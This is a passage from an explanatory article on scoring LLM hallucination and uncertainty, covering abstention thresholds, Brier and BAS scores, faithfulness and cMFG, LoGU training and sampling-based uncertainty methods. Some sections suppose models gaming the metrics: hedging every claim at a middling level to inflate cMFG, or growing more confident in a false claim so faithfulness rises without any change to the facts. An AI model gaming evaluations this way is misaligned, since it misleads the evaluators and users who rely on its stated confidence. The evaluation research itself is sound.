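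The plain answers provide better evidence for stating the rule. At *L* = 1, telling the model about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, without any safeguard. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' plain answers scored below zero even with the rule stated, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Do models apply the threshold?

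Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, their models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But a rise in abstention doesn't show that a model is comparing its confidence with the threshold, because mentioning abstention in the prompt may itself make the model abstain more.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of an explicit option to abstain from that of the confidence threshold, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it substantially. Without the line, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points. In the worst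 case, a model's decisions on 40% of questions didn't fit any fixed level of confidence, such as when it declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one.

Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the rule because they had no usable estimate of their own confidence. The prompt showed a candidate answer, gave the probability that it was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 80%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%, so it only has to compare two numbers. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

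These are small models. Larger ones do respond to thresholds to some extent, but they can still abstain far too often or too rarely. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty in the prompt and found that models' stated confidence stayed level as penalties rose. This is appropriate, because the stakes don't affect whether an answer is true. But the models also failed to abstain more, and their scores on two hard benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, turned sharply negative. They could have made better decisions by using their stated confidence to choose when to abstain.

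The wording of the incentive may matter more than its size. According to Moon, the I-CALM study by Zong and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding abstention changed how selectively models answered much more than penalising errors did, although the two are mathematically interchangeable. The models Moon tested barely changed their behaviour when the reward for abstaining rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon interprets this to mean that the presence of a reward affects a model more than its size. In I-CALM, an explicit "I don't know" instruction also made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions, much as the "I abstain" line did in Moon's tests.

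Training models on such rewards has had mixed results so far. Moon cites a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model's decisions were insensitive to the threshold even after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained on many penalties responded weakly to them, whereas separate models, each trained on one penalty, did well at high ones. Che and colleagues (2026) found that training with abstention as an option can produce a model that always abstains. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the correct decisions at two thresholds, but it didn't follow other thresholds consistently and stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. When trained on four thresholds, the model answered less as the threshold rose, but it failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its choices of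 which questions to answer didn't match the rule it was trained on.

So a developer can probably train a model to abstain at one chosen penalty. It is much harder to train a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states, which is the behaviour open rubrics are meant to encourage.

Alternatively, a program can decide for the model whether to answer. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and had a program give the answer only when the probability exceeded the threshold. A higher threshold therefore never produces more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line, but Moon had adjusted the probabilities on the same questions used for scoring. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program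 did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75%. The program applies the threshold reliably, so its results depend on the quality of the confidence estimate.

### Averaging over thresholds gives a score for confidence

If a program can apply the threshold, an evaluator needs only an answer and a confidence *p* to calculate the score at every threshold. Averaging those scores gives a score for the confidence.

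Take the version that rewards abstaining, and let *g* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At thresholds below *p* the program answers and earns *g*. At thresholds above *p* it abstains and earns *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

*gp* + (1 − *p*²)/2 = (1 + *g*)/2 − (*g* − *p*)²/2.

The term (*g* − *p*)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Up to a factor of a half, the average is therefore the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a term that depends only on whether the answer was right.

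That extra term addresses an objection that Kalai and colleagues raise to measuring hallucination by calibration error. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error and a perfect Brier score of 0. The averaged score gives it 0.5, the same as a model that abstains on everything, while a model that is always right and fully confident gets 1. This seems correct, since an answer given with 0% confidence is no more useful than a blank.

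Averaging the version that penalises errors gives a different result. A correct answer earns 1 at every threshold below *p*, for an average of *p*. A wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) at each of those thresholds, and the average works out to

*p* + ln(1 − *p*),

which is always negative for *p* above 0. This is the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derived by the same route.

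Both scores reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, its expected BAS is *p* + (1 − *q*)ln(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = *q*, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score. The Brier score has the same property, and statisticians call such scores proper.

The two averages weight thresholds differently. Converting the abstention reward into an error penalty means dividing by 1 − *t*, so BAS multiplies the result at a 50% threshold by 2, at 90% by 10 and at 99% by 100. A model that answers wrongly with 99% confidence would have answered even when the penalty for an error was 98 points, and BAS includes that penalty. Under the other average, a wrong answer never loses more than the abstention reward, which is at most 1.

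If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating either 90% or 30% confidence lowers the expected score under the first average by 0.045 points compared with stating 60%. Under BAS, the loss is 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.08 for stating 30%. Like BAS, log loss, another standard measure, penalises confident errors without limit, but it gives the same penalty to a right answer stated with 1% confidence and a wrong one stated with 99%. BAS scores the right answer 0.01 and the wrong one −3.6.

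Moon points out that all proper scores can be built from scores at single thresholds, so choosing between Brier and BAS means choosing how to weight the thresholds. Wu and colleagues weight thresholds equally as a general-purpose default, though their framework allows other weights. Equal weighting is less neutral than it sounds, because it produces either Brier or BAS depending on whether the rule is written with a reward or a penalty. Choosing BAS means letting high-stakes decisions dominate the score.

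Wu and colleagues asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence on three tests. On SimpleQA, all 12 had a negative BAS, so averaged over all the thresholds, abstaining would have been better than acting on their stated confidence. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the larger models scored above zero. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and had a BAS of −5.06. A model with the same accuracy that stated 99.9% confidence in every answer would score −5.10, so GPT-4o's stated confidence gave almost no warning of its errors. The models tested are older ones, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, so the results are weak evidence about models released in 2026. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each improved the results, as did adjusting stated confidence afterwards using questions with known answers.

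BAS has no lower limit, which is a practical weakness. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that one wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the average. A wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues' definition requires confidence below 1. Evaluators must therefore decide how to handle a stated confidence of 100%. A wrong answer loses 3.6 points if they change the 100% to 99%, and 5.9 if they change it to 99.9%.

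### Applying the rules to a long response

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that degrees of hallucination would suit long responses better than the single error used in their theory. Counting the museum answer as one error would score it −*L*, and long answers would rarely be worth giving under that rule. If a response makes six independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 74%, so the model should say nothing at a penalty of 3.

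Scoring each claim separately avoids this. In the museum answer, c1 to c6 have settled verdicts. The response states c1 and c2 correctly, states c4 and c6 wrongly, and hedges c3 and c5. If a hedge counts as an abstention, the score is (2 − 2*L*)/6. The table compares this score with those from two other treatments of hedges, and with the score the model would have got if it had stated only the claims for which its intrinsic confidence exceeded the threshold.

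| Treatment of c1 to c6 | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges count as abstentions | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Hedges count as answers | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The response leaves out the hedged claims | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| The model states only claims with *p* above the threshold | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The last row is the highest at every penalty, so the model would have done better by acting on its own confidence than it did with the wording it chose. At *L* = 1, for example, it would have stated the founder's name (c3) and left out the number of clocks (c6). The last row is still below zero at *L* = 3 because the model's confidence in c4, the customs house, is 0.92, and no threshold below that removes the error.

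The third row shows a problem that short questions don't have. SimpleQA has a fixed set of questions, so a skipped question can still be counted. In a long response, abstaining usually means leaving a claim out, and an omitted claim can't be counted. A response consisting only of c1 would score a perfect 1 at every penalty. Stated abstentions are counted, which causes the opposite problem. If the museum answer added six sentences such as "I don't know who designed the façade", the number of items would double and the score at *L* = 3 would rise from −0.67 to −0.33, even though every false claim remained. Both problems arise because the response determines which items are scored. An evaluator could prevent this by listing in advance what a good answer should cover, or reduce the first problem with a target number of claims like VeriScore's *K*.

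Hedged answers are harder to score. "Its founder was probably the watchmaker Edith Lowen" gives a reader much more information than "I don't know who founded it", so counting it as an abstention ignores a correct and properly qualified guess. Counting it as an answer gives the model no credit for the qualification. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and say that evaluations should be adapted to phrases such as "I would guess". Even one-line answers can be hard to separate from abstentions. Moon scored OLMo 3's replies twice, once with a language model judging whether the whole reply amounted to an abstention and once with a program looking for an abstaining phrase in the first sentence. At the 75% threshold the two scores differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that came from what each method counted as abstaining.

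Scoring confidence directly removes the need for categories, because a hedge becomes a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator then has to choose between intrinsic confidence *p* and decisiveness *d*. Using *p*, the six claims have an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for assigning 50% to every claim. Two-thirds of the total comes from c4. Using *d*, the average is 0.39, much worse than 0.25, because the response states two false claims without qualification.

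BAS widens the same contrast. It is 0.11 for *p* and minus infinity for *d*, though the score for *d* becomes −0.79 if a flat statement counts as 99% confidence and −1.56 if it counts as 99.9%. There is no way to tell which of these a flat statement means, so BAS is poorly suited to scoring confidence expressed in words unless the evaluator caps the confidence level and reports the cap.

Most of the difference between *p* and *d* comes from c6, the claim that the museum has 4,300 clocks. This claim adds 0.09 to the total Brier score if the evaluator uses the model's intrinsic confidence, and 1 if the evaluator uses the wording.

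## Count only errors stated with confidence

A hedged guess such as c5, the museum's possible closure in the 1950s, gives the reader both a claim and a warning, so it doesn't fit a choice between answering and abstaining. Yona and colleagues build their 2026 proposal on such cases. They define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information that a model delivers without appropriate qualification. They treat an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis that the reader can check. By this definition, the museum answer contains two hallucinations, the customs house (c4) and the number of clocks (c6).

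### The case for hedging

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers, and 60 of them are right. If every error counts as a hallucination, the model can avoid the 40 wrong answers only by withholding all hundred, because it is equally confident in the right ones. If it states all hundred without hedging, readers get 40 errors without warning. If it hedges, readers still get the 60 right answers and are warned that any of the hundred could be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to patients trusting a doctor for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything.

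The argument assumes that models can't separate their true claims from their false ones well enough to withhold only the false ones. If they could, they would have little need to hedge.

A hedge could reflect either the chance that a claim is true or the model's own confidence in it. Yona and colleagues choose the second because it is more feasible. Matching words to the truth requires information about the world that the model may lack, while the information needed to match them to its confidence is already inside the model. If its confidence in an answer is 0.6, it has to detect that level and choose a suitable phrase, whether or not answers at that level are right 60% of the time. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one.

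An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), gives two more reasons. First, if a model can't tell which of its claims are true, requiring its hedges to track the truth would make it hedge all of them equally, and the hedges would be useless to the reader. Second, a model that firmly holds a falsehood it absorbed from conspiracy channels would misrepresent its own confidence if it hedged the claim because such claims are usually wrong.

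The second reason is weaker from the reader's point of view, because someone who consults the conspiracy-trained model would be better off with the hedge, even if it misreports the model's confidence. The example also shows that two parts of the proposal can conflict, since the definition of hallucination depends on how the wording compares with the facts, while the goal of faithful uncertainty depends on how it compares with the model's confidence.

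### Calculating faithfulness

The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues supplies the measurement, which has four steps:

1. A judge model, in this case Gemini Ultra, extracts the claims from the response. A response that calls Barack Obama a politician and then guesses at his year of birth contains two.
2. The judge rates the decisiveness *d* of each claim. Earlier work recorded only whether a hedge was present, which put "I'm almost sure" in the same category as "I have no idea".
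3. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge counts the contradictions to calculate the intrinsic confidence *p*. "Hawaii" doesn't contradict "Honolulu, Hawaii", so a change in the level of detail doesn't lower the confidence.
4. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

faithfulness = 1 − mean of |*d* − *p*|

A gap can arise from too little hedging or too much, and the formula penalises both equally. It doesn't use the truth of the claims at all. For the six museum claims with settled verdicts, the calculation is as follows:

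| Claim | True? | *d* | *p* | Gap | Confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, harbour front | Yes | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| c2, opened in 1924 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |
| c3, founder | Yes | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| c4, customs house | No | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Yes |
| c5, repairs | No | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | No |
| c6, 4,300 clocks | No | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |

Three of the six claims are false, so the error rate is 0.50. Two of the false claims are unhedged, so the confident-error rate is 0.33. The gaps add up to 0.93, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.93/6 = 0.845.

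The unhedged guess about the number of clocks accounts for three-quarters of the lost faithfulness. The penalty for the customs house claim is only 0.08, slightly less than for the correct opening date, because the model is a little more confident in the false claim. If the response had hedged c6 to a decisiveness of 0.3, faithfulness would rise to 0.96 and the confident-error rate would fall to 0.17. A change of wording could reveal that c4 is wrong only if the model hedged a claim that it repeats almost every time.

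The definition of a confident error also doesn't specify how much hedging is enough to exempt a false claim. "Almost certainly a customs house" contains a hedge, but few readers would take it as a warning. An evaluator could set a minimum amount of doubt that a hedge must express, or weight each false claim by its decisiveness. The second rule would give the museum answer a rate of (1.0 + 0.4 + 1.0)/6 = 0.40, between the other two rates.

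### Checking the judge against people

A language model judge scores decisiveness, which is meant to reflect how a human reader would take the wording. To check the judge, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers to include hedges such as "highly likely". The judge's average score for each hedge generally matched survey data on the probabilities that people associate with it. For intrinsic confidence, scores based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels for 100 examples.

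*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check of decisiveness with 300 answers and several judges and prompts, and the result was much less favourable to the 2024 scoring setup. That setup's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with average human ratings of the hedges, and a rank correlation of 0.06. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the judge's scores for single answers are noisy and averaging over each hedge hides the noise. *MetaFaith*'s own setup, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.67 on the same test and 0.68 on 800 texts of various lengths that people had rated for decisiveness.

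The most recent check, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), had a better result: a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of short texts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a correlation shows only that the judge's ratings and people's ratings tend to rise and fall together. The faithfulness formula uses the absolute difference between *d* and *p*, so a judge that rated every hedge 0.2 too high could have a perfect correlation and still distort the score.

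### What a cMFG of 0.5 means

Averaging faithfulness over many answers makes comparisons between models misleading. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. If its average confidence is 0.8, it scores 0.8 without expressing any uncertainty.

The 2024 paper therefore introduces conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. The evaluator sorts answers into ten equal ranges of intrinsic confidence, averages faithfulness within each range, and then averages the ten results. The range that includes 15% confidence counts as much as the one that includes 95%, however few answers it contains. A model that always sounds certain scores roughly 0.05 in the lowest range and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall cMFG of 0.5, which is the baseline for wording that carries no information about confidence.

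The baseline applies only to certain kinds of uninformative wording, however. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5. This is correct if the wording switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt, but decisiveness drawn evenly from the whole scale would score 0.67. If every claim has the same decisiveness *c*, the score is

cMFG = 1 − (*c*² + (1 − *c*)²)/2,

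which is 0.5 at *c* = 1 but 0.75 at *c* = 0.5. A model that attached "it's fifty-fifty whether" to every claim would therefore score 0.75, although its words would say nothing about which claims it was surer of.

The most obvious objection to counting only confident errors is that a model could avoid them all by hedging every sentence. Yona and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that hedges must reflect the model's confidence in each answer. The faithfulness formula enforces this for a single claim, since a fifty-fifty hedge on c1 would lower the score by 0.45. But cMFG, the average over all confidence levels, is higher for a model that always hedges at a middling level than for one that always sounds certain. A cMFG above 0.5 is therefore good evidence that a model no longer sounds certain about everything, but weak evidence that it hedges the right claims. An evaluator should also report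 how strongly decisiveness and confidence correlate.

### How faithful current models are

The 2024 experiments tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged any answer, and cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, on questions that were often about obscure subjects, but most scores stayed below 0.60. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge others that changed when the question was repeated.

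Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with no instruction about uncertainty. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness and average confidence were not significantly correlated across datasets.

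The scores also depend partly on which confidence ranges each model's answers fall in, which is a problem with the metric. If the answers covered every range, even the worst possible wording would score at least 0.2. But without an uncertainty prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, so some ranges must have contained no answers.

MetaFaith uses a second language model to write a system prompt that describes the first model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and includes examples of hedging language. On PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG rose from 0.57 with a simple request for hedging to 0.75 with MetaFaith. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. Human raters preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

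It is less clear that the models were reporting their confidence more accurately. When Liu and colleagues removed the language about self-awareness and kept the advice on hedging, GPT-4o-mini still reached 0.68 or 0.69, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the hedging advice alone. A model that worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false would score exactly 0.75. The human preferences suggest that MetaFaith did something more useful than that, but the cMFG scores can't show it.

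In tests by Liu and Cohan, however, a similar self-awareness prompt made a model's choice between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly" a weaker indicator of its intrinsic confidence. They measured how much confidence varied from one hedge to another, as a share of average confidence, in four models. With the prompt, this spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fell for two Qwen models.

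Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by the confidence behind them and checked whether the ranking held from one dataset to another. For Qwen3-32B the rank correlation was 0.88, but this mostly reflected the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Among hedged sentences alone, it fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, although one small Qwen model kept its ranking. Many models, then, fairly reliably separate what they hedge from what they don't, but the strength of their hedges is not informative. This is a reason to simply count unhedged errors, since the count needs only the first distinction.

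### Reasoning models and the meaning of internal confidence

Gani and colleagues studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They scored the reasoning steps instead of the claims in the final answer, and estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways. The first used the model's internal activations, and the second used the probabilities of the words it generated. For the third, they gave the model the reasoning up to that step, had it continue ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

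The three methods gave different results for the same text. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence over whole chains of reasoning was 0.63 with word probabilities but only 0.10 with resampling. The choice of method also changed which model scored as more faithful. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B with the first two methods and slightly lower with resampling.

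These results complicate the feasibility argument. Putting a model's confidence into words may be a manageable engineering problem if the model has one internal level of confidence, but if activations, word probabilities and repeated answers disagree, someone first has to decide which of them the words should match. Yona and colleagues define confidence by repeated answers. This definition at least has a clear meaning for users, because it predicts what the model would say if they asked again.

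The prompts that had worked on other models improved accuracy here but barely changed faithfulness. Using a set of graduate-level questions, Gani and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning examples lowered its faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.53. The model picked up the hesitations and self-corrections of careful reasoning, so its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence as measured from activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Yona and colleagues had similarly warned that a model could learn the style of uncertainty through a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare.

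These faithfulness scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Gani and colleagues modified cMFG to average only over the range of confidence that a model uses. This avoids the problem of empty ranges, but a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.75 by never hedging, so 0.5 is no longer the baseline. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

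### Measuring uncertainty in long answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, work with biographies and other long answers, and use two measures that depend on the facts instead of on repeated sampling:

- Factual accuracy is the share of claims without expressed uncertainty that the evidence supports.
- Uncertain accuracy is the share of expressions of uncertainty that concern something the model is "truly uncertain" about.

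Factual accuracy also counts only confident errors, but it leaves hedged claims out of the total. In the museum answer, four claims (c1, c2, c4 and c6) are unhedged and two of them are true, so factual accuracy is 2/4 = 0.50. The other two are errors, and dividing them by all six claims gave the confident-error rate of 0.33.

To calculate uncertain accuracy, Yang and colleagues turn each uncertain statement into a short question, such as "When was the company founded?", and ask the model. If the model answers wrongly, they treat the uncertainty as genuine. They exclude vague statements such as "I am not sure about her early life".

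This test equates being uncertain with being wrong. If asked who founded the museum, the model would probably answer Edith Lowen, since its confidence in her is 0.60, and it would be right. The hedge in c3 would then count as a mistake, although it matches the model's confidence exactly. Only the hedge in c5 would count as justified, so uncertain accuracy would be 1/2. A hedge on the customs house would get full credit even though the model is 92% confident, because it would get the short question wrong. Uncertain accuracy therefore rewards models for hedging where they are wrong. That helps the reader, but Yona and colleagues doubt that models can do it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there are other possible ways to probe a model's knowledge, and their 2025 follow-up, UNCLE, addresses that question.

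They also trained models to do better on both measures. They fact-checked a model's answers, rewrote some of the false claims as admissions of ignorance, and trained the model on the results. In a second stage, the model learned to prefer these versions to ones that expressed doubt about true claims. These are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

| | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
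| Factual accuracy | 38.8% | 65.4% |
| Correct claims per biography | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Incorrect claims per biography | 27.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain claims per biography | not measured | 6.3 |

The model made 21 fewer errors per biography but added only about six expressions of uncertainty, so it must have omitted most of the errors rather than hedged them. It also lost about five correct claims. The training data replaced "was born on August 15, 1974" with "I am not sure when she was born", which abstains instead of offering a hedged guess. LoGU is good evidence that training can reduce confident errors in long answers, but it doesn't test the main advantage Yona and colleagues claim for hedging, that the reader still gets the hypothesis.

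Uncertain accuracy after training was 80.7% on the biographies and 54.6% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. The LongFact result may be the more impressive one because it beat chance by a wider margin. Doubt expressed at random would have been justified about 61% of the time on the biographies and 14% on LongFact, since those are the shares of original claims that were wrong.

This training also has to suit the model. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of examples can teach a model to say "I don't know" about facts it does know. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by training Llama 3 8B on examples built from Mistral's answers instead of its own. After both stages, its uncertain accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower on all three datasets. This supports the warning, but the effect is small.

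### Confident mistakes and decisive answers

A confident mistake can be perfectly faithful, and the customs house error nearly is. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations, and say that only better knowledge can remove them. They present faithful uncertainty as a complement to making models more accurate. So a faithfulness score can't replace an error rate, and a developer should report both.

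The problem gets worse if developers train models on faithfulness, because a model can close the gap between wording and confidence by changing the confidence. Suppose further training made the museum model output "4,300 clocks" every time. Its confidence in c6 would rise to 1, and the faithfulness of the answer would rise from 0.845 to 0.96, without any change to the text or the facts. This is plausible, since Yona and colleagues cite evidence that standard post-training already makes models more overconfident. The confident-error rate would stay at 0.33 because it doesn't use intrinsic confidence.

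Another objection is that users like decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal isn't meant for creative work, and that a long answer can hedge individual details without qualifying everything else.

The evidence from users is limited but fits this reply. The raters who preferred MetaFaith 83% of the time were comparing it with another prompt that asked for hedging, not with decisive answers, so their preference doesn't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues included the original, unhedged answers in their comparison. Their raters found answers most helpful when the training examples had expressed uncertainty about 20% of the claims, and said it was useful to learn which important facts the model was uncertain about. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency declined noticeably.

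## Use the model's own uncertainty as the hallucination score

Error rates, penalties for wrong answers and counts of confident errors all require knowing which claims are false. Nobody checks most of the answers people get from chat assistants. There is usually no reference text, searching the web for every claim is slow, and the search may find nothing on a subject as obscure as the Ostermere museum. But anyone can ask the model the same question again without a reference text or a search.

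This helps because a model that invents a detail tends to invent a different one next time, while a fact it has learned well usually comes out the same. In *Luq*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of several sampled answers about Ramesses IV, which often agree that he was the third pharaoh of the Twentieth Dynasty but disagree about the years of his reign. A reader can tell which detail to doubt without consulting a history book. The method also scores claims that a search can't settle, such as the origin of the workbench in the museum answer (c7).

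### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token it wrote. The score is 0.11 for a token with a probability of 90% and 2.30 for one with a probability of 10%. Another score, entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Averaging either score over the tokens in a claim gives a score for the claim. Both scores require access to the model's probabilities but no extra samples.

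A token can also have a low probability only because the model could have worded the same fact differently. Claim-conditioned probability, a method that Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to correct for this. Of the leading alternatives to each token, it counts only those that preserve the meaning or contradict it. Suppose the model gives "1924" a probability of 0.6, "1931" a probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 to words that do neither. The method excludes that last 0.2 and calculates 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

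### Agreement across sampled answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt. LUQ, by Zhang and colleagues, builds on this idea with a natural language inference model, a small model that estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. LUQ calculates how strongly each sampled answer supports each sentence and averages the results. One variant, LUQ-Atomic, scores claims instead of sentences. Another, LUQ-Pair, compares each sentence with the best-matching sentence in each sampled answer, because inference models can perform poorly on long passages.

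Bouchard and colleagues tested three versions of the claim-level calculation. For each sampled answer, the inference model gives a probability *e* that the answer supports the claim and a probability *k* that it contradicts it. The three versions score the claim by averaging *e*, 1 − *k*, or *e*/(*e* + *k*) over the samples. LUQ-Atomic uses the third. The table works through an invented example for c3, the claim that Edith Lowen founded the museum.

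| New answer | *e* | *k* | 1 − *k* | *e*/(*e* + *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Lowen as the founder | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Names Lowen as the founder | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Doesn't mention a founder | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Says the town council founded it | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Names another watchmaker | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | | **0.60** | **0.50** |

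The same five answers give a confidence of 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60, almost entirely because one answer doesn't mention a founder. The first version counts that omission against the claim, the second counts it in favour, and the third counts it as half. The second matches Yona and colleagues' definition, used in the museum example, which counts only contradictions. The choice matters little for a short question, since every answer addresses the same point, but it matters more for long answers, which often leave details out.

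In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the first version ranked claims best for every model and dataset. This is likely because models tend to repeat details they have learned well, so an omission is weak evidence of uncertainty. However, this version can give a true but minor detail a low score because the other answers covered more important points instead.

Graph-based methods, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, split every sampled answer into claims, merge the duplicates, and draw a line between each claim and each answer that supports it. Counting a claim's lines gives the same kind of agreement score as before. Closeness centrality instead measures how few steps separate the claim from everything else in the graph. A claim that appears in two typical answers therefore tends to score higher than one that appears in two unusual answers, even though both have two lines.

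### Questioning the model about each claim

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues adapted it to long text in 2024 by having a language model turn each claim into a question. For c3, the question could be "Who founded the Ostermere Clock Museum?" The model answers it several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If three out of five answers name Lowen and the other two each name someone different, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and ln 5 = 1.61 if all five differed.

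Semantic entropy needs questions with one right answer, and some claims are hard to turn into such questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the wording gives it away.

However, asking about claims separately can reveal invented details that sampling whole answers misses. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. The sampled biographies resemble one another, so the false details look reliable, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

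IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, uses this difference:

1. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims.
2. It writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times in a separate session, without seeing the long answer.
3. It estimates what percentage of the short answers contradict the claim or any claim before it.
4. A contradiction raises the uncertainty of that claim and, by a shrinking amount, of the claims after it. IUQ combines this with the agreement across the long answers.

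Fan and colleagues tested six models on biographies of 50 people. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.864 for IUQ, 0.841 for closeness centrality and 0.833 for agreement alone. On 50 broader topics, the figures were 0.740, 0.714 and 0.723. For four of the models, they also tested IUQ without passing uncertainty on to later claims. On the biographies, agreement alone averaged 0.825 for these models, adding the questions raised this to 0.849, and passing uncertainty on raised it to 0.856. Most of the gain came from the questions, but they require a lot of computation. Scoring GPT-4o's 485 long answers took 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers.

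The form of questioning that takes the least compute is to ask the model how likely a claim is to be true, which is called verbalised confidence. Bouchard and colleagues had models choose from six phrases, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". Unlike a hedge in the original answer, this rating comes from a separate prompt, so the model can give a low rating to a claim that it stated without hedging.

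### Which signals rank claims best

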